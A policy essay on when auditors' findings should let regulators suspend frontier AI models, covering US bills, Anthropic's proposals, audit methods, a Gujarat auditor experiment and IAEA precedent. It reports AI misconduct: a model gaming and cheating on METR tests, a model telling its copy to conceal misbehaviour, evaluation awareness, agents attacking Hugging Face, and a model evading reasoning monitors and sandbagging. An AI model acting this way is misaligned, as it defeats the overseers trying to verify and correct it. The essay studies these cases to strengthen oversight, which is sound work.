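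The bill would also make this the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would prevent the government from repeating its June 2026 export-control order on those grounds, though it could still act on other grounds. A later law could create a second route only if it expressly referred to this section of the bill.

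One clause of the bill resembles a licence, because large developers could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file with the Commerce Department. The statement covers the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts, but no safety information. The fine for operating without one is $10,000 a day, which is trivial for companies of this size. Congress could turn the clause into an audit-based suspension by amending the bill to require a clean audit for renewal and raise the fine.

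The FRONTIER Act has made little progress. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows that the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan was reworking it in November and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. It would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. She published an outline on 19 November, but a week later Broadband Breakfast reported that no bill text had followed.

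The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Their Senate majority is short of the 60 votes that most bills need there, and both majorities are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes openings for bipartisan laws on frontier models but calls their scope and timing uncertain.

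### A kill switch and a judge

The AI Kill Switch Act would allow a shutdown without an audit. The bill is before the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, who becomes chair of the House Democratic caucus in January, wanted it passed before the end of the year. Broadband Breakfast reports that it would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. It would cover an operator that offers such a system to others only if the operator earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. A company that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day, twice the maximum under the FRONTIER Act.

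On a plain reading, Lieu and Moran's bill might not have applied to the July breach of Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed two days before they introduced the bill. Companies would have to report only incidents that occur outside structured testing, and the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others. The breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

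One part of the bill would still be useful to an audit-based scheme. It would require companies to keep the ability to stop or shut down their systems, under rules due 90 days after the law passed. An auditor could check that this ability works before it is needed, and a regulator could then order a suspension with more confidence that the developer could carry it out.

Anthropic's draft bill relies on auditors but leaves the decision to suspend a model to a court. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* relays a Politico report of 16 October on the bill. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine developers and their frontier models. If they found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill, they would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The department could then ask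 a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other part of the government could suspend its development, deployment or internal use.

Anthropic's 72-hour deadline resembles the one in the FRONTIER Act, but in that bill the 72 hours begin when the verifier reaches its conclusion. Under Anthropic's version, at least as Politico describes it, an evaluator who became alarmed in the second week of a three-month assessment would have no duty to report until the assessment ended.

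Both bills set the same thresholds for harm, but Anthropic's draft lists fewer causes. It covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control. The FRONTIER Act also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and serious crimes, such as extortion, committed by a model without meaningful human oversight. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

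### What Anthropic now proposes

In his June essay, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft, which have to pass technical tests before they can fly. A government agency, or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects, would test models trained with more than a set amount of compute. The tests would cover four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. If they showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's release or reverse it. Amodei wanted safeguards against arbitrary decisions and political favouritism, and the bill's use of a judge looks like one way to provide them.

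The October draft was narrower than the essay. It referred to an imminent risk where the essay had referred to an unacceptable one, and the listed causes that Politico reported did not include automated research. An Anthropic spokesperson nevertheless told Reuters that the bill represented the framework the company had published earlier in the year.

Six weeks after the Politico report, Anthropic had broadened its position again. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation that apply to companies at or near the frontier. There are five, according to a Japanese news summary by Mynavi News, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

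1. Developers would have to assess risks before public release, and also when they start to train a new frontier model or to use it internally. They would have to disclose serious incidents.
2. A government agency or an authorised third party would test and audit models. If a model posed an unacceptable risk to society, the authorities could block its release, its training or its use inside the company, under a clear procedure.
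3. Independent evaluators would work with access close to that of an employee.
4. A developer would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. The responsible agency could extend the wait.
5. Models at a given level of capability would have to meet matching standards of safety and security. If one did not, the authorities could block its training or deployment.

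The second principle goes further than the June essay, which discussed deployment but not internal use. This matters because a company barred only from releasing a model could still let its own researchers use it.

The fifth of Amodei's principles, which are not yet a bill, comes closest to allowing suspension for non-compliance. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power requires an imminent catastrophe, but under this principle a model could be stopped for failing to meet the standard for its level of capability. If that standard limited access to the weights to a small group of staff, the 140 accounts in the earlier example could justify stopping the model even though nobody had stolen anything. Much would depend on how precisely the law defined the standards.

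Unlike a suspension that follows an auditor's findings, the waiting period in the fourth principle restricts internal use automatically, without anyone finding fault, and gives people time to study the model. If an audit during those weeks found a problem, the agency could extend the wait. That might be easier than a suspension, because nobody would yet be using the model for the restricted research. Anthropic is testing a shorter version, waiting 14 days after training before using a model that advances the frontier for such research.

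Amodei still thinks a general pause in AI development is infeasible and undesirable. That view is compatible with his principles, which would let the government stop a particular model for a stated reason.

He also wants federal law to leave states free to go further in most areas, and he does not want compliance with AI regulation to protect companies from lawsuits. He therefore disagrees with the approach of SB 813, which would have given certified developers a legal defence. Mowshowitz agrees with him on both points but doubts that audits will have much effect. Mowshowitz argues that the major developers already test their models before release, so a law that requires testing does not change much unless a bad result has consequences. He thinks Anthropic should explain how to make sure that bad results have consequences.

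### Promises without a power to suspend

Anthropic's rivals have supported parts of this programme. After Anthropic promised to admit embedded assessors, OpenAI did the same. These assessors would have no power to stop a model.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a self-regulatory body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that oversees stockbrokers in the United States. FINRA writes rules for its member firms, examines them and can fine, suspend or expel them. Firms can appeal to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the government agency that supervises FINRA. An AI body with the same powers could suspend a developer after an examination without waiting for a minister or a judge. But FINRA's sanctions are effective because brokers generally need to be members to do business with the public. A frontier developer could leave a voluntary body that tried to suspend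 it, so Congress would probably have to make membership compulsory.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary agreement that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). Nobody can enforce the accord in court, so a bad audit would not legally oblige a company to stop anything, though it might give the company's board a reason to pause voluntarily.

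### Which instruments connect an audit to a suspension

None of these instruments makes a suspension automatic. The FRONTIER Act's verifier, Anthropic's draft and Amodei's second and fifth principles all allow an audit result to lead to a suspension if an official or a judge decides on one. The link is looser in the EU AI Act, because the Commission can ask for a withdrawal with or without an evaluation. The state transparency laws, the two California bills, the FRONTIER Act's compliance audit and the White House Accord do not link audits to suspension, although a court might do so through its injunction power under the FRONTIER Act. The AI Kill Switch Act provides a shutdown power but no audit that could trigger it.

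| Instrument | Who audits | Result that counts | What follows | Can access stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | AI Office or experts it appoints | Non-compliance or systemic risk | Requests for changes, backed by fines | Yes, on the market; no evaluation needed first |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit (bill) | Third party that the developer hires | Deviation from the developer's framework | Fines or an injunction | Not expressly |
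| FRONTIER Act, verifier (bill) | Licensed private verifier | Imminent catastrophic risk | Referral to the Secretary of Commerce | Yes, including training and internal use |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Registered evaluator | Imminent risk of a listed kind | Report to the Commerce Department, which can go to court | Yes, if a judge orders it |
| Amodei's principles 2 and 5 (proposal) | Agency or authorised third party | Unacceptable risk, or a missed standard | Decision by the authorities | Yes, including training |
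| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Nobody; companies report incidents | No audit result | Decision by the Department of Homeland Security | Yes |
| SB 813 (2025 version) | Approved private certifier | Loss of certification | Loss of a legal defence | No |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | External auditor | None with legal effect | Left to the company | Only if the company chooses |

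## What counts as a finding of non-compliance

A finding of non-compliance needs a requirement, evidence that the developer did not meet it, a statement of how confident the auditor is, and a judgement of how serious the breach was. In the example of the 140 accounts, the requirement is the developer's promise that only thirty named employees can access the weights. The evidence is the list of accounts on the servers, and the auditor can be confident in this evidence because the auditor counted the accounts itself. How serious the breach was depends on who held the extra accounts, whether anyone used them to copy the weights, and what a thief could do with the model.

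*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) sorts evidence about compliance into four kinds. Organisation charts and board minutes show how a company intends to govern itself, and process documents show how it has tried to do so. Interviews and internal messages show what staff do day to day, while logs and tests show what the systems do. Charts and minutes alone could rarely prove a breach. Interviews are more revealing, but employees may hold back if they fear retaliation or expect to profit from a model's release. An auditor who hears about surplus accounts in an interview should still check the servers for them.

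The auditor also needs to record when a breach began and ended. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to work closely with companies, which may fix problems before the results come out. This is good for safety, but if the developer closes the surplus accounts in the last week of the audit and the auditor reports only what is still wrong, the regulator won't learn that 140 people could access the weights for a year.

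### Breaches, dangers and missing paperwork

Breaking the law is the most straightforward ground for a suspension when the law sets a clear requirement, but often it does not. Goyal, Cen and Ho point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) that the July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's SB 53. The law requires reports only of narrowly defined incidents, involving death, injury or catastrophic risk from what a model does outside an evaluation. An auditor checking whether OpenAI had met that duty would have found no violation, even though the agents had attacked another company.

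A developer that breaks its own safety policy may or may not have broken the law. Developers can usually rewrite their policies, so an auditor has to check which version applied at the time. Unless a law or a contract makes the policy binding, outsiders may have no power to act on the finding. The FRONTIER Act would change this by making large developers liable to fines if they depart from their published frameworks.

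A model can also be dangerous even when its developer has kept every promise. Suppose an auditor finds that a model can plan an attack on a city's water supply, and the developer's framework requires no safeguards against that. Homewood and colleagues would leave this to an adequacy review of the framework, which is the verifier's job under the FRONTIER Act, rather than to a compliance review. If a regulator called it non-compliance, the developer could correctly answer that it had broken no rule. The danger itself is a better ground for suspension, and the verifier would report it as a danger if it were severe and imminent.

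Paperwork failures are usually minor. For example, the developer may have thirty accounts, as promised, but a list of names that is two months out of date. If other records show that the developer did what it promised, a deadline for correcting the list should be enough. The failure is more serious if a missing document was the only possible proof, because the auditor then cannot tell whether the developer complied.

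### Promises an auditor can check

Many safety policies are too vague to break. Homewood and colleagues quote a 2025 Anthropic policy under which the company "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions on a model's capabilities and safeguards. Anthropic would comply with that sentence whether or not it asked anyone. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, described its risk thresholds as speculative and subject to refinement. Homewood and colleagues suggest replacing optional clauses with conditional ones that state when the company must consult an expert.

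One way to check a policy is for a reviewer to grade each promise as it stands, for example as compliant, partly compliant or non-compliant. This is cheap and easy to understand, but two reviewers could read the same promise differently.

The company or a contractor can instead break each promise into controls, which are specific measures that a reviewer can test. If the promise is to keep a model's safety case (the documented argument that it is safe) accurate after release, the controls might include two named people to monitor it, a threat review every quarter and a meeting after each new release. The reviewer tests a random selection of controls and records a yes or a no for each, along with any doubts. This leaves much less to argue about when the result could take a model offline. Still, one missed meeting does not prove that the safety case is wrong, so somebody has to decide beforehand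 which controls are serious enough that failing them counts as non-compliance.

In the third method, the reviewer scores the maturity of the company's processes on a five-step scale. Homewood and colleagues think this probably goes beyond what a compliance review needs. A low score would also be a poor trigger for suspending access, since a company that scores two when it aimed for three may not have broken any promise.

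Homewood and colleagues consider three ways a company could respond to a bad result. It could carry on as before, delay actions such as training or releasing a model until it complies in key areas, or delay them until it complies in every area. Even the most thorough package they suggest requires compliance only in key areas, which seems sensible, because otherwise an outdated list could hold up a release. But these pauses are voluntary, and the company could choose which findings it agreed with. An audit-based suspension would have to remove that choice, while still giving the company a chance to correct factual errors. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had committed to commissioning compliance reviews.

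### The four opinions of a financial audit

A long audit may produce dozens of findings, so a regulator also needs an overall conclusion. Financial auditors, who check whether a company's accounts give a fair picture, state theirs in one of four ways. A clean opinion means that the accounts are fair in every way that matters to the people relying on them. A qualified opinion means that they are fair except for a stated problem that is significant but confined to part of the accounts. An adverse opinion means that errors are so widespread that the accounts as a whole are misleading. A disclaimer means that the auditor gives no opinion because it could not get enough evidence and the gaps might affect the accounts throughout.

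For a frontier developer, a clean opinion would mean that the company met the requirements the auditor checked. It would not mean that the model is safe, just as a clean opinion on a company's financial statements does not mean that its shares are a good investment. If the 140 accounts were the only problem, the opinion would be qualified, and a deadline for closing them or a temporary restriction might be enough. An adverse opinion would suit a company that had skipped its tests before several releases, ignored its own release rules and lost track of who could access the weights. The case for suspension would then be much stronger, because the company's published framework would no longer describe how it worked. If the company had kept hardly any records, the auditor would have to issue a disclaimer of opinion, which might by itself justify a suspension.

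These categories depend heavily on how far a problem has spread, which is a poor measure of danger at an AI company, where a confined problem can be the worst one. A thief could take a model's weights from a single unprotected server, even if the developer had kept all its other promises. Financial auditors can also qualify an opinion because evidence was missing on one point, so a rule that restricted a model after any qualified opinion would treat a proven breach and a missing record alike. A safer rule would base restrictions on the particular finding and its seriousness, and use the overall opinion as a summary.

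It is harder to judge how serious a violation is in AI than in finance, where an auditor can compare the size of an error with the company's profit. AI auditors have no equivalent measure. Brundage and colleagues note that there is no consensus even on how large a change in a model's capabilities should require a new audit.

### How much the auditor could have missed

A clean opinion after three weeks of testing is much weaker evidence of compliance than one after two years of full access. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state which of their four AI Assurance Levels they worked at.

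| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months. Queries to several versions of a system, with safety filters on or off; written statements and some interviews | No evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Gaps between documents and practice; anything the company conceals |
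| 2: moderate | Months. Some access to the model's internals; samples of logs; records of compute use and decisions; interviews across the company | The company's test results are reproducible, and it followed its release rules this time | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | Several years. Full access to all models; power to examine any system or decision; continuous monitoring | No undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring; collusion between several parties |
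| 4: very high | Continuous. Several independent teams; tamper-evident records; hardware checks; surprise inspections | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At level 1, the auditor in the example might receive only a written statement that thirty people have access. At level 2, it would have a fair chance of finding the other 110 accounts, because audits at that level should catch basic security failures.

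A low level of assurance weakens a clean opinion far more than it weakens a finding of non-compliance. To clear a company, the auditor has to look everywhere that matters, but it may need only one reliable log to prove a breach, such as 140 people having access when the rules allow fewer. Companies also have reason to hide breaches from auditors, but little reason to invent them. Audits at the lower levels can therefore support a suspension for non-compliance, although they will miss many breaches. As a result, a developer that opens its records may look worse than a rival that shows the auditor very little. Regulators could reduce this unfairness by requiring the same level of audit for models of similar capability.

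Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. Frontier developers can afford this, so access and the supply of qualified staff probably limit audits more than money does. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach took three researchers six days. It covered seven questions agreed in advance, and the researchers could not query the main model involved. The investigation was not a compliance audit, but it was shorter than a level 1 audit would normally be.

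Findings also go out of date, some faster than others. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) expect conclusions about a model's behaviour to go out of date fastest, because users keep finding new ways around its safeguards and the developer keeps changing it. They expect conclusions about access controls and logging to last longer, and those about who makes decisions to last longest. They put the interval between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so a yearly audit might describe a model that the developer has already replaced, though its finding about the 140 accounts could still be accurate.

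### What access, data and computing power add

The assurance levels are based on the assumption that an auditor who sees more will reach better conclusions. Goyal and colleagues tested how far this is true, and whether more data or computing power can make up for limited access. For each of three audit tasks, they trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as the auditor. They varied the probe's access to the audited model, from the model's final answers to its hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output. They also varied the probe's size, as a measure of computing power, and the number of queries or transcripts available to it.

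The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small models with different gaps and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate. A larger probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, on a gap that can range from 0 to 1. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 once the probe was fairly large, but seeing inside the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. That small benefit is to be expected, because the gap is a property of the model's answers, which the auditor can already see.

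In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input, chosen to reverse the result without looking odd. Goyal and colleagues measured how often the probe would rate a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With only final answers, the probe scored about 0.5 however many queries it made. Access to the model's raw score, the number behind each answer, added 0.08 on average. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and access to the one nearest the input added 0.05. With all three, the average was still only about 0.7.

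The third task used four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters and was scored the same way. The probe had to tell whether a reply was a lie. With 3,000 transcripts but no access to the hidden layers, it scored 0.90. With access to one hidden layer and only 100 transcripts, it scored 0.92, so seeing one layer helped more than having thirty times as many transcripts. With one layer and all 3,000 transcripts, it scored 0.98.

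Those scores were for the kind of lie the probe was trained on, in which the model was instructed to deceive. Goyal and colleagues then tested other kinds, such as a model denying that it knew something when a user stated a harmful purpose. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind of lie, the probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. Extra training data often made performance on unfamiliar lies slightly worse.

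The fall to 0.67 matters most for suspensions, because an auditor investigating whether a model deceives its users will not know in advance what kind of lie to look for. A detector that weak could justify further tests but hardly a shutdown. The other tasks suggest that the law should give auditors the access each requirement calls for. With enough queries, an auditor could check a fairness rule through the ordinary paid service, but might need to see inside the model to find out whether the developer is presenting false answers as genuine.

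The exact numbers will probably not carry over to real audits. The models in the first two tasks were tiny, with five inputs each and artificial data, and the third task covered one audit question on a ready-made set of transcripts. The probes also learned from examples with known correct answers, which a real auditor often lacks. Some reported results are the best of 64 runs, so they overstate how well the auditor would do on a single attempt. But an auditor with a better method than these probes might learn more from the same access. Goyal and colleagues say that their results do not represent all possible audits.

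### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor with excellent access may still write a false report if it wants the company to hire it again. The clearest experimental evidence comes from Gujarat, India, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's environmental regulator for two years to test a different way of choosing and paying pollution auditors (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

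Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat had been required to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the regulator. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) on average. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues' shorter report on the experiment, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), puts the cost of a proper audit at 20,000 to 40,000 rupees. Textile plants, which made up most of the sample, were at the top of that range. At those prices, many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

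The experiment covered 473 plants, about half of which kept the old system. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of the others and paid the auditor from a central pool, at a fixed 45,000 rupees in the first year. Independent technical staff repeated the measurements after a random 20 per cent of visits, without warning the plant. In the second year, the researchers ranked the auditors by how well their readings matched these back-checks. They paid the most accurate third 52,500 rupees and the least accurate third 35,000.

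Under the old system, auditors falsely reported a reading within the legal limit in 29 per cent of audits. For particles in chimney smoke, 73 per cent of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the back-checks. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report a false pass. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from using more honest firms. Average pollution fell by a modest 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. Duflo and colleagues think those plants responded most because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

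The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed, although some non-experimental evidence suggests that paying for accuracy helped. They also warn that the results may not apply in other sectors.

A second part of the experiment raised inspections at some plants from about two a year to four. According to a preliminary analysis by Duflo and colleagues, the regulator cited those plants for more violations, but their pollution did not fall significantly. They suggest that the threat of a penalty was still too remote. Gujarat's rules also included a penalty similar to a compute cut-off, since a plant that failed to submit an audit could lose its water and electricity. Yet between 26 and 36 per cent of the plants in each group submitted no audit in a given year, often without punishment. Some claimed that the rule did not cover them. For AI,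 this suggests that a severe statutory penalty will have little effect unless developers expect somebody to impose it.

The conflict of interest carries over to AI, and a power to suspend would make it worse. Taking a major model offline could cost a developer far more than any audit fee, so the developer would have a strong reason to look for a lenient auditor. The FRONTIER Act would ban fees that depend on the result, but Brundage and colleagues argue that such a ban is not enough, because an auditor may still expect a favourable report to bring more work. A levy on all developers could fund a central pool like the one in Gujarat, and a public body could assign the auditors.

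The White House Accord is even less specific. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that it does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She runs a company that sells AI assessments and could gain from stricter rules, but the gap could let a developer hire the firm that designed its safety controls to judge whether those controls work.

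Random assignment would be harder for AI because so few frontier developers and qualified auditors exist. Many experts own shares in the companies they would examine. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company under audit and require others on the team to disclose theirs. In other fields, auditors typically count as too dependent on a client that provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of their fees. A firm specialising in a handful of frontier developers could hardly stay within that limit.

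Back-checks would be harder still. In Gujarat, a second team could sample the same chimney a few days later and get a comparable number. A second AI auditor could count the accounts again or rerun an automated test, if the developer had not changed the system. But if two auditors disagreed about whether a model would deceive its users, there might be no accepted measurement to show which was right. Paying auditors for accuracy would therefore work better for security and record-keeping than for predictions of what a model might do.

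## When the auditor can no longer verify

An auditor may have the company's full cooperation and all the access it requested, and still be unable to reach a conclusion. The tests may no longer measure what the model can do, the model may behave differently when tested, or the auditor may lack the time, staff or tools. A company that denies access can also prevent the auditor from reaching a conclusion, but that is obstruction and calls for a different response.

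No regulator appears to have suspended a frontier model because an auditor acting in good faith could not verify something. The best evidence on this problem comes from model evaluations, and the closest precedent from nuclear inspections.

### Tests that models have outgrown

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, measures their ability by "time horizon", the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. To estimate it, METR gives the model software tasks and records how long each one takes a skilled person. This only works if the tasks include enough that the model fails. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, so METR considers measurements in that range unstable. With so few long tasks, one lucky success can change the estimate a lot.

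In June 2026, METR (2026) ran into a second problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It detected a higher rate of cheating, meaning exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy, than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored such attempts.

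| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None given |

The lowest estimate puts the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, while the highest is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. When METR left out the cheating, it had no data for several of its most informative long tasks. It concluded that none of the three numbers was a robust measurement.

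Despite the failed test, other scores that OpenAI shared, together with the long-term trend, suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. METR therefore did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research, or that it had reached the Critical level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. When a test fails, an auditor may still be able to verify a model's capabilities from other evidence.

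Some of the other evidence in METR's evaluation came from OpenAI, the developer, which weakens the conclusion. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

Longer tasks would help, but they are slow and expensive to make. Someone generally has to pay a skilled person for a month of work to establish that a task takes that long. By the time the new tasks are ready, the developer may have released a model that can do them.

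### Models that behave differently when tested

Some models can recognise signs that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If a model then behaves differently, the auditor learns little about how it behaves outside tests. METR observed substantial evaluation awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the test environment, but did not quantify it. OpenAI had also told METR about incidents inside the company, including some in which the model instructed another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

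METR was fairly reassured that the misbehaviour was easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR would be more worried by a future model with far fewer visible faults, because training might have taught it to avoid detection. The auditor could not then tell from a clean test result whether the model was well behaved or was hiding its faults.

The Transluce experiments, in which models adapted to who appeared to be asking, add some measured evidence, although the average effect was small. Researchers disagree about the remedy. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors must find ways to sample a model when it does not detect that it is being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that sampling does not let anyone anticipate new problems. Sampling still seems worth doing, but a regulator deciding on a suspension needs to know what a model might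 do next, and sampling mostly shows its past behavior.

To catch a model that behaves well only under test, auditors have also been able to read its chain of thought, the intermediate steps that many models write out before they answer. People or monitoring software can check these steps for signs of deception. Monitorability is the extent to which the steps reveal misbehaviour.

Monitorability fell with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being caught and could sometimes get past the monitors during sabotage tasks. Astra's system card, the technical document released with it, calls the decrease "substantial",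 as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

These results do not show that Astra deceives its ordinary users. OpenAI says that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade. It found no sign of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text, and it reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. But in the system card, OpenAI also reports a decline in its standard monitorability tests, which include conditions where nobody encourages evasion. The essay *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes this passage and predicts that within a year, monitoring of written reasoning will very probably fail to do the job developers now give it. That is one commentator's forecast, but OpenAI itself wants auditing techniques that do not depend on the chain of thought.

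Developers have some influence over how much an auditor can read. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts' alarm at OpenAI's use of looped Transformers. This design passes information through the same layers of a network repeatedly, so the model can do more work before it writes anything. The experts feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all, though they did not necessarily think it had made Astra harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting non-profit, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard.

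### Too little time and too few people

Sometimes the evidence exists but the auditor lacks the capacity to examine it. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs expertise to match every role on the development team, because it cannot audit a role that none of its members understands. Few organisations could assemble such a team. Brundage and colleagues say that one of the field's most urgent tasks is to increase the number of audit providers quickly without losing quality.

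Better tools would also help, but some do not exist yet. According to the United Nations brief, current techniques for understanding the inner workings of models are inadequate for proving anything reliable about them to outsiders, and even developers have trouble verifying many properties of their own models. METR says that an ordinary pre-release evaluation cannot show whether a developer's training is just teaching its models to evade monitoring, because that would take deep access to the company's internal systems.

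An auditor can also lose the ability to verify after a successful audit. Because conclusions go out of date, Brundage and colleagues want every finding to come with a list of its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one of them fails. Suppose an auditor clears a model partly because its written reasoning is readable, and an update makes the reasoning unreadable. The clearance would lapse on the day of the update, even though the developer had broken no promise.

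A shortage of auditors is a poor reason for a suspension. If the auditor could finish verifying with two more specialists and six more weeks, the regulator should usually provide them, perhaps at the developer's expense, and ask the developer not to expand the model's use in the meantime.

### What the nuclear rules allow

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has faced the problem of missing proof for decades. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections of all their nuclear material. Using that material for a weapon is called diversion. The Agency's inspection agreements follow a model document, INFCIRC/153. Paragraph 19 of that document lets the Agency's Board of Governors act if it finds that the Agency is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion", so the Board does not have to prove that the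 state diverted anything.

Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, explains this from a review of the negotiations. The drafters thought that the Agency would rarely be able to prove diversion, since inspectors were unlikely to find a finished weapon. They wanted the Board to be able to use its powers without a definitive finding, but not over trivial matters. The Board must therefore consider how much assurance the inspections have provided and give the state every reasonable opportunity to offer reassurance. If the state ignores this opportunity, the Board has another reason to act.

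The clause is narrower than it looks. Carlson does not think the Board can infer diversion just because it lacks information. He would require enough evidence to make diversion more likely than not, and a serious investigation of any reasonable explanation from the state. Commenting on Iran's agreement, the IAEA's legal adviser said that an inability to verify may follow when a state acts inconsistently with its obligations, and that the Board may then choose to act. Neither account fits a case in which the state complied fully but the inspectors' instruments failed.

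Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute sets out the Board's powers if it does act. When a state does not comply, the Board must tell it to correct the problem at once, and must report the non-compliance to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state does not fully correct the problem within a reasonable time, the Board may cut or suspend assistance from the Agency or its members, and may ask for materials and equipment back. The Agency can also suspend a persistent violator's membership rights. Under paragraph 19, the Board may also make these reports when the Agency cannot verify, and may take the other measures where they apply.

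These powers cover only outside help, so the Board cannot switch off a reactor that a state built on its own. A regulator that could cut off only rented chips would likewise be unable to suspend compute for a developer that owns its data centres.

The Agency can also respond more mildly, by not renewing an earlier conclusion. IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020) records that Agency staff could no longer conclude that all nuclear material in one state remained in peaceful use. An AI auditor could likewise withdraw a clean opinion, which would alert customers and insurers to a change while the model kept running.

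### North Korea in 1993

The Board used the clause against North Korea in April 1993. A year earlier, North Korea had declared a small quantity of plutonium, which it said it had separated from spent reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste, and the IAEA (1993) told the Security Council that the two did not match. The waste implied that North Korea had separated plutonium it had not declared, and the plutonium implied that there was waste inspectors had not been shown. Inspectors could not tell from the samples whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

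To resolve this, the Agency wanted samples from two sites at the Nyongbyon nuclear centre that appeared to hold waste. Satellite pictures indicated that one site was a building with a hidden lower storey, and that somebody was covering the other with earth and planting trees there. North Korea replied that both sites were military and had nothing to do with its nuclear programme.

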